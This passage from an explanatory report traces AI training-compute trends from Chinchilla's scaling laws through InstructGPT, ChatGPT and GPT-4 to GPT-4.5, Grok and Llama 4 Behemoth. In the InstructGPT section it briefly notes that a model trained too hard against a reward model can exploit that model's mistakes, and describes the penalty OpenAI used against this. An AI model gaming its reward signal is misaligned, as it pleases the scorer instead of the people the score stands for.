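Here E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited training. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. Once a model is very large, the second term is small, so adding parameters lowers the loss only slightly and doesn't reduce the third term.

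All three methods give the best model size and token count as powers of compute:

| Method | Best N grows as | Best D grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model sizes | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate. With ten times more compute, each should rise about 3.2-fold.

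Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models and relied on losses from partway through, when the learning rate is still high and the loss is worse than in a run planned to end there. This made short runs look less effective than they are. Short runs matter most at small budgets, so the best model size appeared to grow faster with budget than it does. Most of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also much smaller than Hoffmann and colleagues', many with under 100 million parameters.

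### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind could test the result directly because it already had Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model announced in December 2021. Using the new analysis, DeepMind estimated that the best model size for Gopher's training compute of 5.76e23 FLOP was 40 to 70 billion parameters. It trained Chinchilla at the top of that range, with the same compute as Gopher and over four times as many tokens.

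| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Megatron-Turing NLG had the most extreme imbalance between parameters and training data, with about a fortieth of Chinchilla's tokens per parameter. DeepMind estimated that a model with 520 billion parameters is the best choice only with 3.4e25 FLOP of compute and 11 trillion tokens. That is 40 times the compute Microsoft and Nvidia used, and more than the estimate for GPT-4. DeepMind's figures for Gopher's compute budget, scaled up to Megatron-Turing NLG's, give an optimal model with about 80 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens.

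The next table shows the test results in percent. The prompts for MMLU, which has exam questions on 57 subjects, included five worked examples, while those for the first five tests included none. BIG-bench is a collection of varied tasks, and DeepMind used 62 of them.

| Test | GPT-3 | Gopher | Megatron-Turing NLG | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 76.2 | 74.5 | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 79.2 | 80.2 | 80.8 |
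| PIQA | 81.0 | 81.8 | 82.0 | 81.8 |
| Winogrande | 70.2 | 70.1 | 73.0 | 74.9 |
| BoolQ | 60.5 | 79.3 | 78.2 | 83.7 |
| MMLU | 43.9 | 60.0 | not reported | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench | not reported | 54.4 | not reported | 65.1 |

The gain is clearest on MMLU. In 2021, the average forecast from 73 competitive forecasters was that the best score would be 57.1 percent in June 2022 and 63.4 percent in June 2023. Chinchilla passed the June 2023 forecast 15 months early, with no more compute than Gopher. It beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects and did worse on four.

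The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. DeepMind also changed the optimiser (the rule for updating the parameters), and it reports that this change alone improved results. Chinchilla was also trained on far more text, so its training data was more likely to include some test questions. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put more weight on tests such as MMLU and BIG-bench, where they considered such leaks less of a concern. Chinchilla and Gopher were also their only two comparable large-scale runs.

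Megatron-Turing NLG's poor split between parameters and training data certainly wasted compute, but a modest increase in scale over GPT-3 and an uninformative choice of tests probably also contributed to its disappointing scores. On the tests the two models share, Chinchilla's lead is mostly small, and it scored slightly lower on PIQA. But these tests are bad at separating large models. Gopher scored below GPT-3 on LAMBADA and level with it on Winogrande, yet beat it by 16 points on MMLU. Smith and colleagues didn't include MMLU, so their results may understate what Megatron-Turing NLG could do.

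Megatron-Turing NLG set a record for training compute but improved benchmark scores only slightly. Chinchilla made the larger advance with roughly half to two-thirds as much compute, depending on the estimate. A system that flagged the largest training runs would therefore have flagged Megatron-Turing NLG instead of Chinchilla.

### Why parameter counts mislead

Parameter count was the most publicized figure for language models in 2021, but it was a poor guide to training compute, even among dense models. Chinchilla had less than half as many parameters as GPT-3 but used nearly twice as much compute.

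Mixture-of-experts models make the problem much worse. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Google's Switch Transformer, published in January 2021, had 1.7 trillion parameters by Hoffmann and colleagues' count, but took relatively little compute to train. A model of that size that used 1 percent of its parameters for each token would need about a tenth of GPT-3's compute per token, despite having almost ten times as many parameters.

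Wu Dao 2.0, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was also a mixture-of-experts model with more than a trillion parameters. Its size attracted attention in 2021, but parameter count alone doesn't show how large its training run was. Commenters on LessWrong noticed this when they compared it with Megatron-Turing NLG, and Smith and colleagues doubted that parameters in mixture-of-experts and dense models are equivalent.

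Chinchilla also made parameter counts unreliable for tracking progress. The model, published in March 2022, performed better than DeepMind's December 2021 model, Gopher, with a quarter as many parameters.

### What became of the Chinchilla rule

Developers turned the result into a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. The finding that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion has more support than the exact ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues found similar growth rates on two other datasets, one of them computer code. But their third method recommended only 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, which implies about 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 per parameter.

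*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the data behind that third method. It concluded that the published confidence intervals were implausibly narrow and that a corrected fit agrees with the other two methods. This resolves the main inconsistency in the original results and leaves the rule roughly unchanged. Two caveats from the original paper still apply. The best model size seemed to grow more slowly at high compute budgets, so the rule may recommend models that are too large, and none of the runs trained on the same data more than once.

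The bigger change has been in what developers try to optimise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that the rule gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget and ignores the cost of running the finished model. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the full cost is roughly

total compute ≈ 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

where T is the number of tokens the model processes in use. Once T reaches three times D, running the model has cost as much compute as training it. A developer who expects heavy use should therefore choose a smaller model and train it for longer than the rule recommends. Meta's Llama 2-70B, for example, had about 29 tokens per parameter. Such a model is somewhat less capable than its training compute would allow, but unlike Megatron-Turing NLG it is cheap to run.

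## ChatGPT and GPT-4, jumps on the trend line

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Few AI releases have attracted as much attention, but neither stands out on a chart of training compute. OpenAI made ChatGPT by giving an existing model a small amount of extra training. GPT-4 did set a record for training compute, but the amount was about what one would expect from the growth since GPT-3.

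### Teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions

A pretrained language model continues text, which isn't always what its user wants. When OpenAI asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, the model wrote three more story assignments. This was a plausible continuation, because one writing exercise often follows another on a web page.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe OpenAI's solution, a version of GPT-3 called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors helped to train it in three steps:

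1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from OpenAI's models. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score.
3. The fine-tuned model answered 31,000 more prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the fine-tuned model to earn higher scores.

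The reward model turns rankings into scores by treating the difference between two scores as a prediction:

probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the score. Equal scores predict an even split, and a 2-point lead for A predicts that people will choose it 88 percent of the time. The reward model's score only approximates what people like, so a language model trained too hard to maximize that score can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the language model's answers drift from those it gave after the first step.

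All this took very little compute compared with pretraining. The table converts the paper's figures for the largest model into FLOP.

| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | FLOP | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 3.1e23 | 100% |
| Imitating written answers | 4.9 | 4.2e20 | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 5.2e21 | 1.6% |

OpenAI used less than 2 percent more compute to produce a model whose answers the contractors preferred to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By the usual formula, pretraining a model of that size on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens takes about 2.3e21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's total.

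The small model didn't know more than GPT-3, though. When OpenAI added a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompts, the large InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85 to 71 percent, so some of the improvement came from making the task clear. Tuning also lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI reversed part of this loss by mixing some pretraining into the last step of tuning, but the tuned model still trailed GPT-3 on some tests.

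The contractors' ratings and the benchmarks measured different things. About 57 percent of customers' requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, while about 18 percent were for classification and question answering, the tasks that benchmarks mostly test. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences to those who had, so the model hadn't just learned its own trainers' tastes. But all the contractors judged how well an answer served the person asking, and a model can get better at that without gaining new knowledge.

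### Usefulness, adoption and ability

OpenAI (2022) said in its launch post that it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, but added conversations to the training data in which trainers played both the user and the assistant. The underlying model was from the GPT-3.5 series and finished training in early 2022. AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI had trained this series on text and code from before October 2021.

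ChatGPT's release in November 2022 did not coincide with a giant training run. If its post-training took as much compute as InstructGPT's, it took less than a thousandth of what the frontier trend predicted for the largest run that month. OpenAI didn't say how much compute GPT-3.5 had used, so that model's distance from the trend is uncertain. OpenAI later called GPT-3.5 a "test run" for the system that trained GPT-4, which suggests that GPT-3.5 was the smaller run.

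Thompson (2022), in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, reports that ChatGPT reached a million users within five days and 100 million within two months. GPT-3 had taken up to two years to reach a million. But ChatGPT was free and open to anyone, while OpenAI had long admitted GPT-3 users from a waiting list. ChatGPT's faster growth is therefore poor evidence of how much the model had improved, though it is good evidence that people found the product useful and easy to get.

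GPT-3.5 had improved on GPT-3, though. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on MMLU's exam questions, and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0 percent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Epoch AI's *GPT-3 175B (davinci)* lists a score of 9 percent for GPT-3, and OpenAI reported 57 percent for GPT-3.5. OpenAI published the GPT-3.5 scores in March 2023 without saying which version it had tested, so we can't date the gains exactly. Much of the underlying ability probably existed by early 2022, when pretraining finished.

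The public saw three changes at once. Pretraining had made the model more capable, post-training had made it more helpful, and the free chat page let everyone try it. Only pretraining took much compute, and it had ended months before the public reaction. An alarm based on compute could at best have warned of GPT-3.5, but not of when OpenAI would offer it to the public.

### Extrapolating from GPT-3 to GPT-4

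GPT-4 is a harder test of the compute explanation because it was a new and much larger model. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1e25 FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the run rather than on benchmark scores.

OpenAI released GPT-4 2.79 years after GPT-3. Starting from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP,

- at 4 times a year: 3e23 × 4^2.79 ≈ 3e23 × 48 ≈ 1.4e25 FLOP
- at 5 times a year: 3e23 × 5^2.79 ≈ 3e23 × 89 ≈ 2.7e25 FLOP

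These are Epoch AI's two projections before rounding, with GPT-4 between them. Growth of 4.6 times a year would lead exactly from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If the estimate for GPT-4 were off by up to a factor of three in either direction, the rate would be between 3.1 and 6.8 times a year, almost the same range as the trends available in June 2020 gave.

The trend lines that Sevilla and colleagues published in 2022 give a different answer. The table extends them to March 2023.

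| Baseline | Value in March 2023 (FLOP) | GPT-4 relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, growing 4× a year | 1.4e25 | 1.5× |
| GPT-3, growing 5× a year | 2.7e25 | 0.8× |
| 2022 line for large-scale models | about 2e24 | about 10× |
| 2022 line for language models | about 1.2e24 | about 17× |
| 2022 line for all models since 2010 | about 3e23 | about 60× |

The last two lines describe typical models, and GPT-3 had been at least as far above them. But GPT-3 was only 1.6 times above the line for large-scale models, so someone who relied on that line in 2022 would have found GPT-4 surprisingly large. The line rises slowly, partly because AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are high up near its start. The faster growth rates fit better, but they were estimated with hindsight.

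GPT-4 also passes both record tests. It used about eight times as much compute as Google's PaLM, from April 2022, which was the largest earlier run in Epoch AI's account.

### What GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the two models on exams written for people. OpenAI did not train the models specifically for these exams. Some questions had appeared in the training data, so OpenAI also scored each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

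| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (US lawyers) | 213 of 400, about 10th percentile | 298 of 400, about 90th |
| LSAT (US law school admission) | 149, about 40th | 163, about 88th |
| US biology olympiad semifinal | 43 of 150, 31st to 33rd | 87 of 150, 99th to 100th |
| AP Calculus BC (advanced high school) | 1 of 5, 0 to 7th | 4 of 5, 43rd to 59th |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5, 8th to 22nd | 2 of 5, 8th to 22nd |
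| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 260, below 5th | 392, below 5th |

GPT-4's best-known result, on the bar exam, was probably inflated. According to *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a reanalysis by Martinez put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July and the 45th percentile of qualified lawyers, but only the 15th percentile of qualified lawyers on the written sections. These results are still far better than GPT-3.5's, but well short of the top tenth.

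On standard benchmarks, GPT-4 had to compete with systems that developers had built or trained for the particular test:

| Benchmark | GPT-3.5 | Best earlier system | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 70.0 | 75.2 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.1 | 87.3 | 92.0 |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 48.1 | 65.8 | 67.0 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 64.1 | 88.4 | 80.9 |

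The GSM8K score deserves less weight because OpenAI included part of that benchmark's training set in GPT-4's pretraining. The clearest gain was on MMLU. The best MMLU score rose by about 31 points in the 29 months from GPT-3 to Flan-PaLM, the Google model that held the record before GPT-4. GPT-4 added another 11 points in about five months, cutting the error rate by almost half. At the earlier pace, that gain would have taken seven to ten months, depending on whether the pace is measured from late 2021 or from GPT-3. By this rough trend, GPT-4 was a few months ahead.

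GPT-4 is on the trend by another measure, the time horizon estimated by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, that GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's, and that both gains fit the longer-term trend. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because METR calculated GPT-3's nine-second horizon years after the model's release and has few models from that period.

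GPT-4 also helps distinguish ability from usefulness. OpenAI found that the pretrained model and the version trained with human feedback did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, so GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining. Human raters preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70 percent of 5,214 prompts, a smaller margin than InstructGPT's 85 percent over GPT-3. The comparison is loose because the raters and prompts differed, but it suggests that a little post-training pleased users at least as much as a new generation of pretraining did.

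### Predicting a large run from small ones

OpenAI says that it predicted some of GPT-4's results in advance. Shortly after the run began, it fitted a formula to the final losses of smaller models trained in the same way:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

L is the loss, C is training compute, and b is negative. The constant c plays the same role as E in the Chinchilla formula, so the loss falls towards c as compute grows. None of the smaller models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, that is about 2e21 FLOP, roughly what GPT-2 took. The formula accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own code, which wasn't in the training data.

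Predicting programming ability was harder. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve HumanEval problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. The published chart covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

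These forecasts are impressive, but they cover much less than people sometimes assume. OpenAI published no advance predictions for the bar exam or MMLU, and it acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Earlier models had got worse with size at hindsight neglect, a task that involves judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, but GPT-4 reversed the pattern. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) addressed the prediction problem, which was still open a year later.

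An outside forecaster had also tried to predict GPT-4's performance from published scaling laws. In *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, the forecaster judged the predictions of loss and of some capabilities fairly accurate. The MMLU forecast of 79.4 percent correctly implied a new record, but only by about 4 points, whereas GPT-4 beat the old record by 11.

### How steady growth produces a sudden change

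GPT-4 could follow the compute trend and still seem like a sudden breakthrough. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that the difference from GPT-3.5 could be subtle in casual conversation but appeared once a task was complex enough. Small gains on each step compound when every step must be right. If a model's error rate per step falls from 10 to 5 percent, its success rate rises from 90 to 95 percent on a one-step task, but from 12 to 36 percent on a 20-step task.

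Exam percentiles can also exaggerate steady progress, because human scores bunch together in the middle of the range. On the bar exam, a gain of 85 points out of 400 moved the model from a failing score to a passing one and, by OpenAI's estimate, from about the 10th percentile to about the 90th. Near the top of the range, a gain of 40 points on the reading and writing part of the SAT, a college admission test, moved GPT-4 only from about the 87th percentile to the 93rd.

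Infrequent releases make the steps between models larger. If OpenAI had released a new model every year on the same growth path, each would have used 4.6 times as much compute as the last, and users would have seen the improvement in smaller steps. A model can therefore cross a threshold that people care about even when its training compute is on trend. To predict such a jump, a forecaster needs to know both where the threshold is and how fast compute is growing.

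### Was GPT-4's size a visible signal?

GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. This increase was arguably the real warning, regardless of the industry's trend. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a later OpenAI model with GPT-4 as its baseline, quotes a description of a convention in which each whole version number meant a 100-fold increase. GPT-3, a 160-fold increase, impressed people, but Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2.7-fold increase, didn't. For these three models, the increase over the earlier model matches the reception better than the distance from the frontier trend does.

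Only people inside OpenAI could see the ratio, because the company withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute from its technical report, citing competition and safety. The report's charts of OpenAI's predictions give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers couldn't work out the total. Fortune (2023) quoted Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI complaining that the 98-page paper also disclosed nothing about the training data.

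Outsiders could have guessed GPT-4's training compute to the right order of magnitude, but not precisely enough to tell whether it was above or below the trend. Microsoft had announced in May 2020 that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs, and OpenAI's launch announcement mentioned another machine designed with Microsoft. Three months on 10,000 A100 chips at 40 percent utilisation would give about 1e25 FLOP, half of Epoch AI's later estimate. But outsiders did not know how many chips OpenAI had used, which kind they were or how long the run had lasted.

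The 70-fold ratio also depends on which model counts as GPT-4's predecessor. Most users compared GPT-4 with ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and OpenAI hadn't disclosed that model's compute. The ratio partly reflects how long OpenAI waited between models.

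## GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok, large runs that underwhelmed

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model so far, on 27 February 2025, after two years in which every new OpenAI model was smaller than GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had released Grok 3 ten days earlier. Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April, and xAI released Grok 4 in July. All four models caused far less excitement than GPT-4. None of their training runs was unusually large for its date, so they are poor evidence about what compute outliers achieve, though many people concluded from them that larger runs were no longer worthwhile.

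### How much compute did GPT-4.5 use?

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute. *GPT 4.5* quotes a video in which Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, describes "aiming for another 10x jump" after GPT-4. No single cluster had enough chips available, so OpenAI had to train the model across several. A tenfold increase also fits the company's convention of using 100 times more compute for each whole version number, since half a version would then be a tenfold step. The model's system card, a safety report by OpenAI (2025), also mentions a tenfold improvement, but in computational efficiency rather than the amount of compute used.

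Outsiders have tried three ways of estimating the total:

1. **Size and data.** The newsletter Interconnects, in *GPT-4.5: "Not a frontier model"?*, supposes that GPT-4.5 had five times GPT-4's parameters and twice its training data, which gives ten times the compute. These are guesses, and they don't quite fit together. The article also suggests about 600 billion active parameters for GPT-4.5 and about 200 billion for GPT-4. That is a threefold increase, which with twice the data gives only six times the compute.
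2. **Hardware.** Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. An H100's peak speed is about 989 trillion operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2e26 FLOP and the high ends give 5.6e26. The middle is about 2.6e26, or 12 times GPT-4's compute.
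3. **Benchmark scores.** Epoch AI gives GPT-4.5 only 6.4e25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's total, in its list of models above 1e25. It appears to have inferred this figure from the model's test results.

The third estimate is no use here, because it is derived from the very scores under examination.

The hardware estimate is the best of the three, but still rough. Epoch AI's method doesn't adjust for arithmetic precision, so the count could be up to twice as high if OpenAI trained partly with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. OpenAI may also have used chips outside the Arizona site. The comparisons below use 2e26 FLOP, which is ten times GPT-4's compute and well within the hardware range.

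### Four runs against the trend

Epoch AI has better evidence for the Grok models. It estimates that Grok 3 took 4.6e26 FLOP to train, based on the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Musk. This made Grok 3 the first model in Epoch's data above 1e26 FLOP. Epoch puts Grok 4 at about 5e26. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that some people think xAI may have completed a run of 1e27 FLOP, but calls this dubious and notes other estimates closer to 1e26.

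Behemoth is easier to estimate because Meta disclosed the main numbers. It is a mixture-of-experts model, and Meta announced 288 billion active parameters and more than 30 trillion training tokens:

training compute ≈ 6 × 2.88e11 × 3e13 ≈ 5.2e25 FLOP

Epoch AI gives the same figure, marked as preliminary because Behemoth was still in training at the time.

The next table starts from GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP in March 2023 and applies growth of 4 to 5 times a year.

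| Model | Date | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Trend value (FLOP) | Relative to trend | Relative to largest earlier release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | 2.9e26 to 4.5e26 | 1.0 to 1.6× | 9× |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 2e26 | 3.0e26 to 4.7e26 | 0.4 to 0.7× | 0.4× |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 (preview) | 5.2e25 | 3.5e26 to 5.5e26 | 0.1× | 0.1× |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5e26 | 5.0e26 to 8.4e26 | 0.6 to 1.0× | 1.1× |

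GPT-4.5 was somewhat below trend. Even the top of its hardware-based compute range is less than twice the value on the slower trend line. Grok 3 and Grok 4 were roughly on trend, and Behemoth was far below it. Comparing these models with the previous record for language models gives the same result as comparing them with the overall record, because the largest earlier models were all language models.

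Grok 3 used about nine times the compute of the previous record holder, Gemini Ultra, but was still on trend because fourteen months had passed without a larger known run. GPT-4.5 may briefly have held the record without anyone outside OpenAI knowing. Epoch AI thinks it was probably trained from May to September 2024, and if it used 2e26 FLOP, that would have been four times Gemini Ultra's total.

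### What GPT-4.5 did better

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares the new model with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model from May 2024, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model released four weeks before GPT-4.5. The scores are in percent.

| Test | What it asks for | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high setting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answers to hard science questions | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
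| AIME 2024 | Answers to competition mathematics problems | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes for real software faults | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond | Paid freelance programming jobs | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| MMMLU | Exam answers in many languages | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| MMMU | Answers to questions that include images | 69.1 | 74.4 | not reported |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, but it was far behind o3-mini in mathematics and on one of the two programming tests. It therefore doesn't meet the benchmark criterion for a capability jump on several important tasks, because a much cheaper model had already scored higher.

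GPT-4.5 did best on factual recall. It correctly answered 62.5 percent of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, compared with 47 percent for the reasoning model o1, 38.2 percent for GPT-4o and 15 percent for o3-mini. On PersonQA, which asks about people, it scored 78 percent, compared with 55 percent for o1 and 28 percent for GPT-4o. One would expect extra pretraining to help most with recall, because a larger model trained on more text has more room to store facts.

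OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's on 57 to 63 percent of queries, depending on the query set. This was a smaller lead than GPT-4 had over GPT-3.5, when it won 70 percent of comparisons. METR measured GPT-4.5's time horizon at about 30 minutes and found its general performance to be between GPT-4o's and o1's.

### Reception and withdrawal

The first version of GPT-4.5's system card stated that it "is not a frontier model", a line OpenAI later removed. Interconnects wrote that the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had taken models from okay to good, while GPT-4.5 took them only from great to really great. It also reported that when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy polled people on writing samples, most preferred those from the smaller GPT-4o.

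GPT-4.5's price made its modest improvement hard to justify. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) lists it at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10, and o1 cost $15 and $60. The basic version of GPT-4 was also expensive in 2023, at $30 and $60, but it had no close competitor at a thirtieth of its input price.

On 14 April, less than seven weeks after the launch, OpenAI told developers that on 14 July it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. OpenAI (2025) said that its new GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many key capabilities at much lower cost. Techzine pointed out that GPT-4.5 stayed available to paying ChatGPT users.

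VentureBeat reported that developers protested as the GPT-4.5 shutdown approached. One developer replied to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* (2025) that GPT-4.1 was still far behind GPT-4.5 in their own tests. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-generated summary of OpenAI's video, someone at the company said that people liked the model much more than expected. That may be true of ChatGPT users, but it is hard to reconcile with withdrawing the model from developers a few weeks after launch.

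### Had pretraining stopped paying off?

Transformer traces the dispute over scaling to autumn 2024, when news outlets declared it dead and AI companies were reportedly disappointed with the returns to larger pretraining runs. GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm this. Its defenders say it improved about as much as should be expected from its extra compute.

On a logarithmic scale, the increase in compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was only about half as large as the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which supports them. By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and the 70-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would lower it by about 19 percent. GPT-4.5 also arrived after two years of improved versions of GPT-4, so most users never compared it with the original.

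In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow tried to test whether GPT-4.5 scored worse than its compute would predict. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Since methods had little time to improve between releases, differences in the models' scores should mostly reflect pretraining compute. The blogger fitted a curve to these scores and used it to predict GPT-4.5's score, assuming the model had ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the prediction.

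This is a sensible test with several weaknesses:

- The eight models come in only five sizes, and Meta made the two smallest partly by training them to imitate larger ones.
- The largest used 3.8e25 FLOP, so the curve has to stretch more than sixfold beyond its data.
- GPT-4.5 had newer post-training than Llama 3, which could have raised its scores. A reader of the post made a similar objection, adding that nobody can separate the two effects without access to the underlying pretrained models.
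- If OpenAI used 5e26 FLOP instead of 2.5e26, the predicted scores would be higher and GPT-4.5 would look worse.

The post's second method compares GPT-4.5 directly with GPT-4 and assumes that training became four times more efficient each year. Over two years, this gives a 16-fold efficiency gain on top of the tenfold increase in compute, so better methods account for more than half of the expected improvement on a logarithmic scale. A good match with the curve would show that compute and methods together produced the predicted improvement, but it would be weak evidence about the effect of compute alone.

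Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimate, though useless as a measure of compute, implies that GPT-4.5 scored like an efficient model trained with 6.4e25 FLOP, about a third of what OpenAI probably used. The method is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and sometimes by a factor of 5, so the shortfall may not be real. Even if it is, it needn't contradict the Llama result, because Epoch AI compared GPT-4.5 only with models at least as efficient as Llama 3. GPT-4.5 could have beaten the Llama curve and still have done worse than the best methods of 2024 would allow.

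Another defence of GPT-4.5 cites its SWE-bench score, which some people say is ten times GPT-4's. If so, GPT-4 scored about 4 percent. GPT-4o scored 30.7 percent, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at between 1e25 and 5e25 FLOP, close to GPT-4's. About four-fifths of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 had therefore come without a much larger run. Scores also depend on the software that lets a model open files and run code, which improved over the same period. The comparison is better evidence for improved methods than for the benefits of pretraining scale.

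### Was the competition fair?

GPT-4.5 most obviously underperformed reasoning models, which had a kind of training that it lacked. Epoch AI assumes that this training added only 1 to 30 percent to the compute of the underlying model. If o1 was built on GPT-4o, it took at most about 6.5e25 FLOP, a third of GPT-4.5's likely total. GPT-4.5's losses to o1 at mathematics therefore show that OpenAI had found a better use for additional compute, not that pretraining had stopped working.

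This excuse only partly explains GPT-4.5's disappointing reception, because the model also struggled to compete with models that weren't reasoning models. OpenAI itself considered one of them, GPT-4.1, a good enough replacement. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. That is an outsider's guess about OpenAI's opinion, but it fits the company's decision to withdraw the model.

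Some of those smaller models may have owed their quality to GPT-4.5. Developers often use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. According to Interconnects, OpenAI probably distilled GPT-4.5 into what was then the latest version of GPT-4o, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If so, the large run also improved the smaller models' scores, and comparing GPT-4.5 with them understates what the run achieved.

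OpenAI's researchers gave another reason to expect weaker returns. They say in the video that compute was the main constraint up to GPT-4, but that with GPT-4.5 data had become the tighter limit in some areas. More compute helps less if the additional text is repetitive or low-quality. The loss can keep falling as predicted while the model learns little that users care about.

The evidence best supports the view that GPT-4.5's gains were real and probably close to what ten times more pretraining compute should produce, but that other methods were delivering larger gains for less money. Neither GPT-4.5 nor Grok 4 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is unsurprising for GPT-4.5 because o1 had come out first.

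### Grok 4 and Behemoth

Grok 4 is harder for defenders of scale to explain, because xAI did give it reasoning training. When it came out, it led some difficult tests, including the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. But Transformer reports that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Claude Opus 4 used 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP, so Grok 4 used between 2.5 and 10 times as much.

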